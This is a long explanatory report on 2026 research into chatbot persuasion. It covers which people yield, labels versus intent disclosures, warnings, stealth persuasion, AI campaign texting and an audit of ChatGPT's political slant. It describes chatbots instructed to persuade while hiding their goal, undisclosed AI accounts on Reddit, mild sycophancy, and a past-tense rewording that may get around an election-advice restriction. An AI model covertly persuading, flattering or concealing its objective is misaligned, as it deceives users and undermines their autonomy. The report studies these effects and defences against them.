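People don't always yield when an AI challenges them. In a University of Michigan study of 482 American adults, reported in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, participants chose what to do in an imagined dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI then either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it. Agreement made them more confident, but disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence. Those it challenged found the AI more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using it again for such conversations.

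This seems to conflict with the many experiments in which chatbots talked people out of their opinions. But participants here saw only one response, so the AI couldn't answer their objections. The dilemmas also had no right answer, which makes it easy to dismiss a different view, especially one from a machine with no experience of relationships.

Cheng and colleagues left open whether flattery makes people surer of themselves or criticism makes them think again. The Michigan study points to flattery, at least for imagined dilemmas and a single reply. That is discouraging for developers, since an AI that disagrees more often may lose users without changing their minds.

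### Who yields most?

People respond very differently to the same chatbot. Among people without flags in the DISARM experiment, the belief shift averaged 15 points with a standard deviation of 25. If the shifts followed a bell curve, about one person in six moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's objective, and about one in four moved away from it. Part of this spread comes from imprecise use of a slider, but some people were probably much easier to move than others. Researchers can't yet predict very well who is easier to move.

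#### Trust and personality

Trust in AI is the most plausible predictor of who yields. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that people who changed their opinions more tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and outgoing. They also had a higher "need for cognition", meaning they got more enjoyment from thinking hard.

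If much of an AI's persuasive effect comes from factual claims, that could explain the last finding. People who enjoy working through such claims would have more to be persuaded by, though one might expect them to see through a weak argument. The same trait could help someone learn from an accurate chatbot but also make them easier to mislead with invented evidence.

The word "only" in the paper's title is too strong for correlations of this kind. A statistical model that combined people's backgrounds, personalities and engagement left about two-thirds of the differences in opinion change unexplained. People may also trust an AI because they found it convincing before. In the DISARM experiment, the flags lowered both trust and how far people's beliefs shifted. This is consistent with trust making people easier to persuade, but the flags could have affected the two separately.

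#### Prior opinion and subject knowledge

In conversations, people who start out opposed usually move the most. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, well above the effect on Trump supporters in the US. About one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they intended to vote, compared with about one in 25 in the US, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, argues that this contradicts a popular theory in political psychology that people ignore facts that conflict with their party loyalties.

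Opponents may shift more partly because they have more room to move on the scale. But a study by the sociologist Robb Willer, reported by Stanford University, found that AI-written messages had their strongest effects on people who already supported the policy. The difference may be that a written message can't answer an opponent's objections as a chatbot can. Action also differs from opinion change, since the extra petition signatures in the work by Hackenburg and colleagues came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

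Knowing a subject probably helps people resist persuasion, but the evidence is indirect. Chatbots swayed people more on little-known ballot measures and invented funds than on famous politicians, and quiz takers followed Claude's advice less once they had seen it argue for an answer they knew was wrong. However, people also tend to have strong feelings about familiar topics, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of knowledge. The DISARM experiment didn't test this effect, because it deliberately gave people topics on which they had low confidence. They were probably easier to sway than they would have been on subjects they knew well.

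#### Age, AI literacy and loneliness

These experiments barely tested the common assumption that old people are especially easy to manipulate. Age did not predict how much people changed their minds in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. Only 14 of the 488 people in the DISARM experiment were over 65, and nobody was under 18. Older people who sign up for online studies are also likely to be more comfortable with technology than their peers, so even a larger group of them might give misleading results.

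AI literacy, an understanding of what AI systems can and can't do, has not been shown to protect people much. In the interviews by Shi and colleagues, people who rated their own understanding highly were not consistently better at recognising dark patterns. Smith and colleagues also measured literacy, but they report no comparison between people with more and less of it, which would have been difficult because 87% of participants rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-ratings may also reflect confidence more than knowledge. A proper test would measure what people know, or teach some of them and compare them with the rest.

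Most of the evidence on loneliness is about attachment to companion apps, where lonelier people tend to use chatbots more. They may also be easier to persuade, since they may value the chatbot's approval and have fewer friends to ask for a second opinion. But a lonely person who has found AI disappointing company might trust it less than average. Researchers would need to measure people's loneliness before they talk to an AI with a hidden objective, then check whether it predicts who gives in.

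Comparisons between India, the UK and the US suggest that nationality matters for some outcomes, but neither nationality nor the other traits predict well how an individual will respond. Even if trusting people yield more on average, many distrustful people will yield too, so a company that protected only the users it judged vulnerable would miss many who needed help.

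## Which warnings and disclosures help people resist?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does almost nothing to protect them from persuasion, but telling them that it may be trying to change their minds roughly halves the AI's persuasive effect. Two papers from August and September 2026 support this, and older research on warnings is consistent with it. Europe's new transparency rule for chatbots may therefore do little to help people resist persuasion, because it requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI but not what it is trying to achieve.

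### An identity label against an intent disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two notices directly. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the 60 policies from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing ones on which people had been fairly easy to persuade. The chatbot's instructions, from the same experiments, told it to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

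A computer randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The chatbot had no information about who was in which group, so it could not adapt to what people had read.

| Notice | What people saw | Shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 |
| Identity label | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, explaining that the partner was a chatbot and not a person, and a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 |
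| Intent disclosure | The same card and badge, plus the policy the chatbot would argue for, its instructions, and the fact that it had orders to hide its goal. The banner repeated that it was instructed to change their opinion | 6.3 |

The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the identity label (margin of error 4.4 to 9.3), after adjustment for people's starting attitudes. It worked about as well on the half of the policies where people were easier to persuade as on the other half.

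Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also report that the estimated effect pointed the same way on all 60 policies. But only about eight people per group discussed each policy, so the statistical model pulled every policy's estimate towards the overall average, which could have hidden some exceptions.

People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0) and didn't leave the conversation early. More of them openly disagreed with the chatbot (15.5%, compared with 7.1%). They also reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments and found it more manipulative, but they weren't clearly angrier.

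### How to show that a label does nothing

An ordinary statistical test can't show that a label has no effect. It can only fail to find one, and a study that is too small will fail to find almost anything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof the other way round:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about. Here it was 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations.
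2. They test whether the data rule out a reduction of 3.7 points or more.
3. They test whether the data rule out an increase of 3.7 points or more.
4. If the data rule out both, the true effect probably lies somewhere in between, and they call the two conditions equivalent.

Each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error, so running both is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits inside the limits. The adjusted difference between the identity label and no notice was 0.06 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.1, well inside the limits.

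The limits were rather wide, since a label that cut persuasion by 3.6 points would have removed more than a quarter of the chatbot's effect, a reduction many regulators would welcome. But the interval is narrower than the limits, so the label probably removed no more than about a sixth of the effect, and the best estimate is that it removed none. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

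### Why the label adds so little

The simplest explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked whom they had talked to, 98% to 99% of people in every group said an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. Almost 30% of the people without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. Of those who did see the label, 97.8% remembered it, so few people overlooked it.

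This can't be the whole explanation, though, because labels also fail when they tell people something new. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers had corrected the message's factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

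When a policy message had no label, 31% of participants thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. When it was labeled as AI-written, nearly 95% believed an AI had written it. Yet support for the policies rose by about 9.7 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (margin −1.7 to 2.0). Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them.

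The word "expert" in the label may have made the AI more persuasive than a plainer label would. Gallegos and colleagues also collected their data in 2024 and deliberately chose policies that few people argue about. Older participants were an exception to the overall result, moving about three points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert.

Earlier studies often found that people gave lower ratings to anything labeled as AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. In another, people thought an adviser less competent once they learned it was an AI, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. Much of the apparent conflict in these findings comes from the difference between what people think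 of a message and how it affects their opinions, since a reader can disapprove of the author and still be persuaded.

In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades partly because it seems to record something that happened, and a label removes that reason for believing it. A label doesn't weaken a written argument, such as one for cheaper imported medicines, in the same way, because the argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it.

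### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting data. They say it requires anyone who provides an AI system meant to deal directly with people, such as a chatbot, to make sure users know it is an AI. The article doesn't prescribe a design. Their experiment used the European Commission's own badge, a card that people had to keep open for at least ten seconds, and a banner above and below the chat. A line of small print that meets the requirement is unlikely to work better than these disclosures.

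The participants were British, so the experiment tested the idea behind the rule, not its effect in the EU. Such a rule also has purposes besides preventing persuasion. People may have a right to know whether they are confiding in a machine, regardless of how knowing affects their opinions. A label could also matter more where people can't easily tell whether they are talking to a machine, such as on the phone.

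Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators borrow from the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to choose its audience, it must also explain the main criteria. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but the same principle would mean telling Nadia that the company wants her to buy the fund and has instructed the chatbot adviser to recommend it.

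### A general warning

A much less specific warning may be enough. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short paragraph that could appear next to any chatbot. It explains that language models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present only one side of an issue.

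The researchers ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. In one, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged four ratings and a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the other, people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. After the general warning, some of them saw an extra sentence that stated which answer the AI was told to argue for.

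| Topic | Warning | Reduction in the shift, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 political questions | General | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| 15 political questions | General, plus the direction of the argument | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Naming the direction added no detectable benefit, but with about 400 people per group, the second experiment could have missed a benefit of a point or two.

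Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48% (margin 37% to 59%). The absolute reduction was 2.1 points (margin 0.7 to 3.4). Unwarned people shifted by 8.4 points on average, so someone who would have moved from 40 to about 48 might have stopped at about 46.

Those figures don't match, since 2.1 is only a quarter of 8.4. The percentage is an average of each reduction divided by the shift among unwarned people who discussed the same topic or met the same style of argument. The 2.1 and the 8.4 are separate averages, weighted differently. The 8.4 is also very imprecise, with a margin from 0.5 to 16.3. A reduction of about half is still the best single estimate, but the narrow margin around 48% understates the uncertainty.

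The shifts also include some change that the chatbot didn't cause. It nearly always argued against people's initial position, so some of the 8.4 points may be the same kind of drift as in the DISARM experiment. Such drift doesn't bias the comparison between warned and unwarned people, but it would mean the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures imply. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

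### What the successful warnings have in common

The British disclosure revealed a particular chatbot's instructions word for word, while the American warning only explained what language models can do. Their absolute effects aren't comparable, because the British experiment used policies on which people were easy to persuade and the American experiments included questions, such as gay marriage, on which many people have settled views. Proportionally, though, both seem to have removed about half of the persuasion. In both cases, people learned before the conversation began that the system might be trying to persuade them.

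Psychologists reached a similar conclusion long before chatbots. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined 17 studies in which some people got a warning shortly before a persuasive message and others got only the message. Warned people ended up 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded, somewhat more than the 0.25 in the British experiment. It hardly mattered what the warning contained:

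- that someone would try to persuade them: 0.45
- the topic and the position, without mention of persuasion: 0.42
- all of these together: 0.39

This fits Orchinik and Rand's result that naming the direction added nothing. It fits less well with reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom to choose. If reactance were the cause, a warning that openly mentions persuasion should have worked best. Wood and Quinn think that warnings work mainly by making people prepare a defence. People who had to write down their thoughts between the warning and the message resisted more strongly. In three studies that distracted people during that interval, the warning had no detectable effect.

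The distraction studies also partly answer an objection to the 2026 experiments. People who have just read that a chatbot wants to change their opinion may report less change only because they don't want to look gullible. If that were the whole explanation, distracting them shouldn't make much difference. But these are three small laboratory studies from the last century, so they don't rule the objection out.

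Warnings also worked much better on subjects that affected people directly. In six experiments that varied this, the effect was 0.92 standard deviations when the outcome mattered to people, for example when students read about new exams they would soon have to take, and practically zero when it didn't. That might explain why a warning and "Sponsored" labels did so little for the shoppers in the Princeton experiment, most of whom would rather have had a dollar than their book. But it isn't a full explanation, because the intent disclosure worked on the British participants even though they rated the importance of their policy at only about 43 out of 100.

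A warning can briefly backfire. When people expected an expert to argue against their view, they moved towards the expert's position by 0.71 standard deviations before hearing the argument. Wood and Quinn suggest that agreeing in advance spares people the embarrassment of giving in later. The effect did not seem to last once the message arrived, so it is probably harmless if a conversation follows straight away.

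### Inoculation

Inoculation goes further than a warning by showing people a weak version of an argument and a reply to it. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that this builds up defences against stronger versions, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. For example, Nadia might read the claim that cash savings are always a mistake, along with the reply that it makes sense to keep money she will need next year in cash. She then has an answer ready when the chatbot makes the same case more cleverly. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation makes people more resistant than no preparation.

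None of the three experiments in the 2026 papers tested inoculation, since people saw no arguments in advance. Inoculating people against a chatbot would be harder than against an advertisement. Inoculation requires predicting the topic and the arguments, and a chatbot can discuss anything and make dozens of claims in 15 minutes.

Teaching people to recognise tactics avoids this problem, because the same tactics appear on every topic. The briefings in the small AI Watchdog experiment taught people to do this but did not clearly reduce compliance.

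### How far the protection goes

Even people who had read the chatbot's instructions moved 6.3 points towards the policy it was promoting. In the older studies, too, warned people who received the message were 0.21 standard deviations more favourable than people who had received neither warning nor message. Repeated reminders may do better. The live flags in the DISARM experiment reduced the belief shift by 78%, but they relied on inside information about the chatbot's plans.

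#### Repetition

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, which their experiment couldn't test because everyone saw it only once. Even so, only 79% of people who saw the intent disclosure remembered it at the end of the survey, despite the compulsory ten seconds and the banner. People who see the same disclosure every day will probably pay less attention to it. Among people who took it in, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points.

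The older research doesn't settle this either. Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning, but the effects of a school lesson about AI persuasion would have to last for years.

#### Dishonest companies

A company that wants to deceive its chatbot's customers will leave out an intent disclosure or make it misleading. Even honest organisations have a reason to avoid disclosure, because people who saw it thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point each on a seven-point scale. The identity label had neither effect. If disclosure were voluntary, organisations that told the truth would lose influence and goodwill to those that didn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosure should be compulsory and open to audit.

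A general warning doesn't require the persuader's cooperation, so a browser, a phone maker or a school could provide it. Orchinik and Rand showed theirs just before the conversation, so we don't yet know whether it would work if people saw it much earlier.

### More discerning, or only more sceptical?

A warning that makes people ignore everything a chatbot writes would protect them from manipulation and also from good advice. The British experiment shows that this is a real concern, because the persuasion it halved was mostly accurate. The chatbot made 12,681 checkable claims, and an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of them as accurate. (In 2025, a version of GPT-4o with the same instructions managed only 62%, so newer models may be able to supply more facts without getting more of them wrong. The fact-check is the same automated one, with the same weaknesses.)

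Being less moved by accurate claims can be reasonable. If Nadia believes her chatbot is neutral, she can reasonably take its silence about bad years as a sign that the fund hasn't had any. Once she knows it was instructed to promote the fund, she can no longer infer that from its silence, and she should give the same true facts less weight. Some of the 6.8 points may reflect this kind of discounting, but the experiment can't show how much, or whether people discounted too far.

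To find out whether a warning makes people more discerning or only more sceptical, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's honesty as well as the warning. Suppose that, without a warning, an honest chatbot and a misleading one each move people by 12 points. If a warning cuts both shifts to 6, people have only become more sceptical. If it cuts the honest chatbot's shift to 11 and the misleading one's to 4, they have become more discerning. None of the three experiments had this design, since every participant talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade, and Orchinik and Rand leave the question to future work.

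The warning had no clear effect on people's trust in generative AI in general, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale (margin of error from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). The researchers take this as a sign that the protection was at least partly targeted. But people can keep the same general opinion of AI and still dismiss a sound argument from the chatbot they are using.

Blanket scepticism of AI could make accurate health information less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also covers a study of 554 participants in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human. These results conflict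 with those of Gallegos and colleagues and with the conspiracy experiment by Boissin and colleagues, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, an identity label reduces persuasion. Disclosing an intent to persuade could reduce it more. If a health agency openly told people that its chatbot was meant to change their minds about a vaccine, the chatbot might lose half of its effect, while an anti-vaccine group could keep the full effect of its own chatbot by disclosing nothing.

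## Do the effects found in experiments appear in ordinary life?

The large effects researchers find in experiments have mostly not appeared in ordinary life so far, at least in politics. A chatbot that spent eight weeks quietly arguing against people's views on an economic policy changed their opinions about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, experts saw no clear sign that AI advertisements or foreign campaigns had swayed the results. Neither finding is much reassurance for someone like Nadia, who brings up her savings herself and asks for advice.

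### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In most persuasion experiments, participants discuss a subject because the researchers told them to. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls this "enforced exposure". In ordinary life, people open a chatbot to draft an email or find a recipe, and politics may never come up.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under these more natural conditions. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

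| Type of persuasion | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

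The design is strong because both kinds of persuasion concerned the same policy and the study randomly assigned people to one or the other. The open conversation also shows that people's views on this policy were far from fixed, so stubbornness can't explain why the quiet chatbot had so little effect.

The smaller effect, 0.034 standard deviations, may be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two such groups has a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations either way. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow the margin, but it could still exceed 0.034. The true effect could also be two or three times as large, but it would still be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

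### Do experiments overstate the danger?

The 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the quiet chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy, so quiet argument may be a weak technique or a strong one that can rarely be used. If everyone mentioned the policy, quiet argument hardly worked. If only one person in ten did, and the chatbot had no effect on the others, the shift among that tenth would be 0.34 standard deviations, almost as large as after the open conversation.

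An audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives a rough idea of how many people discuss politics with ChatGPT. Shortly before the midterms, 160 American users asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them from their past conversations. For 41%, the answer indicated that they had discussed politics, elections or government. That figure covers any political subject at any time, so far fewer people would probably raise a particular economic policy within eight weeks.

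For that policy, whether the technique was weak or rarely used makes little practical difference, because few people changed their minds either way. The distinction matters a great deal for subjects that people often raise, such as health, money and shopping. In the Princeton book experiment, everyone had come to choose a book, and 61% picked one that the chatbot had been told to promote. Nadia also started the conversation about her savings, so the company didn't have to wait for a chance to bring them up.

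One economic policy can't represent all of politics either. People probably ask about a war or a tax rise more often while it is in the news. A company could also tell its chatbot to slant its answers on dozens of subjects at once, or to bring up a policy unprompted, though politics would be harder to hide in a reply to someone asking for a recipe.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave people political tasks and let them talk freely with a liberal, conservative or unbiased chatbot. A few messages with a biased chatbot swayed people's views, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025). The chatbots often did this by changing how they framed a topic. They could sway people without openly lobbying them, but people needed a reason to discuss politics, which the tasks gave them.

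Eight weeks is also short compared with the years over which newspapers and television may shape opinion. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites research on repetition and longer studies that support the idea of slow, long-term media influence. One of its sources is a 2021 paper by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof on tabloid campaigns and Euroscepticism in England. However, a newspaper puts its chosen subject in front of readers every day, while the quiet chatbot could address its subject only after users mentioned it.

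However, the 21 points may overstate the lasting effect of a single open conversation. Vanguard reports that only a third to a half of the effect remained after a month in earlier experiments with voters.

#### One point across millions of people

A shift of one percentage point could matter if enough people used the same chatbot. Among 20 million voters, it would change 200,000 answers, enough to decide a close election.

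The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, pushing supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other, so much of the change would cancel out in a national total. To shift national opinion, a company would have to push everyone in the same direction, and it would gain little from those who already agreed. It would also need control of a popular chatbot. A political party or foreign government can't easily rewrite the instructions of a chatbot that belongs to someone else.

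Survey experiments therefore overstate the danger if people read them as election forecasts. They were designed to measure how persuasive a conversation is once it takes place, and Kalla's open conversation gives no reason to doubt those measurements.

### Where is all the influence?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that AI beats expert humans at persuasion in studies. Since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use this technology, he expects to see it working somewhere, but he finds no evidence that it is. He thinks this gap matters beyond politics because persuasion is a rare task with no clear right answer where people can compare an AI's test results with its real-world performance.

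The lack of evidence from ordinary life is good evidence against very large effects but weak evidence against modest ones. If chatbots were moving whole electorates by 10 or 20 points, pollsters would surely notice, but they could not distinguish a one-point shift from ordinary polling error or the effects of other campaign events. Influence can also go unseen because the data are private. If a shop's chatbot steered customers towards its more profitable products, the evidence would be in sales records that the shop has no reason to publish.

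#### Attention is scarce

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Oxford researcher Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Participants in experiments are paid to talk to a chatbot, but voters can ignore it.

Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. Campaigns would welcome a saving of a quarter to a half, but it would hardly transform politics. The estimate comes from Chen and colleagues' earlier paper, in which a chatbot did no better than a short campaign video. A more persuasive chatbot would win over more of the people it reached, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter even if reaching people cost just as much.

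#### Rival messages may cancel out

Competition could also hide the effects of AI persuasion. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots each moved the other candidate's supporters toward its own. If both campaigns had used equally persuasive chatbots on equal numbers of opposing voters, many people would have changed their minds, but most of the changes would have cancelled out in the overall result.

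Opposing campaigns cancel each other out only if both reach voters. Campaigns compete in public, but Nadia's conversation has no rival chatbot to mention the fund's bad year. Even when the effects on votes cancel out, the process harm remains, because the people each campaign misled have still been misled.

#### Private conversations are hard to observe

*Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), a commentary in Daily Maverick, points out that only the user sees a chatbot's reply, so watchdogs can't track it. By contrast, journalists and rival campaigns can see a television advertisement and complain about it. Princeton CITP has audited chatbot conversations with the help of volunteers, so the commentary goes too far in claiming that nobody ever does. But such audits depend on volunteers sharing the replies they receive, and a company with something to hide has little reason to help.

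AI accounts can go unnoticed in public too. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. The accounts tailored these comments to each person's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which they inferred from the person's earlier posts. The researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment ended. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the draft paper was taken down.

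The case shows that AI accounts can argue with strangers for four months before the public hears about it, but it is not good evidence that they can change minds in everyday life. The paper was withdrawn, so nobody can properly assess its results, and people on this forum have asked for counterarguments, which makes them unusually receptive.

### Texts and advertisements in the midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI to hold text conversations with voters. The campaign gives an AI agent its speeches, press releases and other material, and the agent texts voters and answers those who reply. One vendor, Convos.ai, also scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Campaigns can read the full conversations, and most states don't require them to tell voters they are texting with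 AI.

Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says it sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a back-and-forth conversation with the AI agent.

In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, about one person in 25 changed how they intended to vote. At that rate, 35,000 conversations would change only roughly 1,400 voting intentions, spread over all the races the firm worked on. The true number may be lower, because people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the experiment, also cautions that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", Vanguard reports.

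The few who reply may be unusually engaged. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, though an hour of texting can include long gaps. He described a woman who told the agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never told anyone. The agent had identified itself as a "digital assistant" at the start.

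Stories like this show that people will confide in a campaign's AI, but not that it wins votes. Vector sells the service and supplied the figures itself, and they count conversations rather than changes of mind. Santalucia says the firm trained its AI in deep canvassing, which did poorly in the 2025 experiments. Deep canvassing may do better with people who chose to reply and have an hour to spare.

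AI advertisements reached far more people. By the last weekend before the election, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 of them, mostly from Republicans, and over $187 million spent promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. One video showed James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that he won, as did his party nationally. Many of the ads showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have seen them as manipulative.

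Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, so their defeat doesn't prove that the advertisements failed. The advertisements also couldn't respond to what people said, so they offer little evidence about chatbots.

Foreign campaigns seem to have had trouble finding an audience. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from their own circles. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in CNA that some attempts may not have come to light, partly because the people targeted have little incentive to say so.

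### What ChatGPT told voters

Campaign texts have to compete for people's attention, but many voters go to chatbots with their own questions, so slanted answers would reach them without that competition. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on the wording of the survey question.

Princeton CITP tested whether ChatGPT's memory of past conversations changes the political slant of its answers, using participants in five states with close Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions to ChatGPT from the participants' own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice, such as which Texas Senate candidate would suit someone worried about the cost of living. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory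 on and twice with it off. Two AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They were not shown which answers had used the memory.

The researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election, with the voting questions in the past tense.

| Result | Just before the election | About a week after |
|---|---|---|
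| Participants | 160 | 167 |
| Voting-advice answers that recommended a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Extra difference in slant when only one answer used memory, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Shift towards the user's own party with memory on, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.08 (could be chance) |

ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary even when the memory setting doesn't change. The third row accounts for this by showing how much more two answers differed when only one used memory than when both had the same setting.

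The pull towards the user's own party was small. Before the election, switching memory on moved an answer at least one point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least one point further away 14% of the time. The difference came mainly from what the answers emphasised; ChatGPT's tone and the political leaning of its sources hardly changed. The pull also appeared in the order in which answers listed the candidates, a measure that didn't depend on the AI judges. For Democratic users, the share of answers that listed the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% with memory on.

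A slant like this would tend to confirm people's views, whereas Kalla's chatbot was built to challenge them. The slant looks more like mild sycophancy than an attempt to win votes. The audit measured only the answers, so it doesn't show whether those answers affected anyone's opinion. The results are preliminary, and the researchers wrote the questions, which may differ from what these users would have asked.

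ChatGPT was less reticent after the election. Princeton CITP found that it recommended a candidate in 5.5% of voting-advice answers, usually a Democrat, and equally often with memory on and off. Before the election, 78% of answers to such questions had cited Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI built into ChatGPT. A week after the election, none did. The researchers can't tell whether this changed because the election was over or because the questions were in the past tense. If the past tense was enough, a voter could have got around the restriction before the election by rewording the question that way.

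### Slant that nobody asked for

A chatbot can favour one side without a hidden objective. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with more varied viewpoints, notes that most larger language models lean slightly to the left on average. In the Princeton audit, answers to a set of news questions leaned almost a full point towards the Democrats, averaging −0.93 before the election and −0.92 after it.

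That score needs careful reading because the judges were language models, which may have a slant of their own, and because an accurate answer can also help one side. For example, if tariffs have raised prices, an answer that explains this will make the party in power look bad, whoever writes it.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, study the same problem in historical accounts. They distinguish latent bias, which is already in the model, from prompting bias, which comes from the instructions someone gives it, and examine how each influences readers. A disclosure of intent can reveal an instruction to favour one side, but it won't reveal latent bias if the company gave no such instruction.

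People may also be less guarded when they ask about history. Someone who asks what caused a strike a century ago has little reason to look for a political message in the answer. Any summary leaves most things out, and a reader who doesn't already know the history can't tell whether the selection favours the strikers or their employers.

Whether such a slant does harm depends partly on what people would have read otherwise. Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the 2025 political experiments, has made this point about chatbots in general. A mildly slanted summary may be better than a fiercely partisan website but worse than a good encyclopedia.

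### The maintainer who said no

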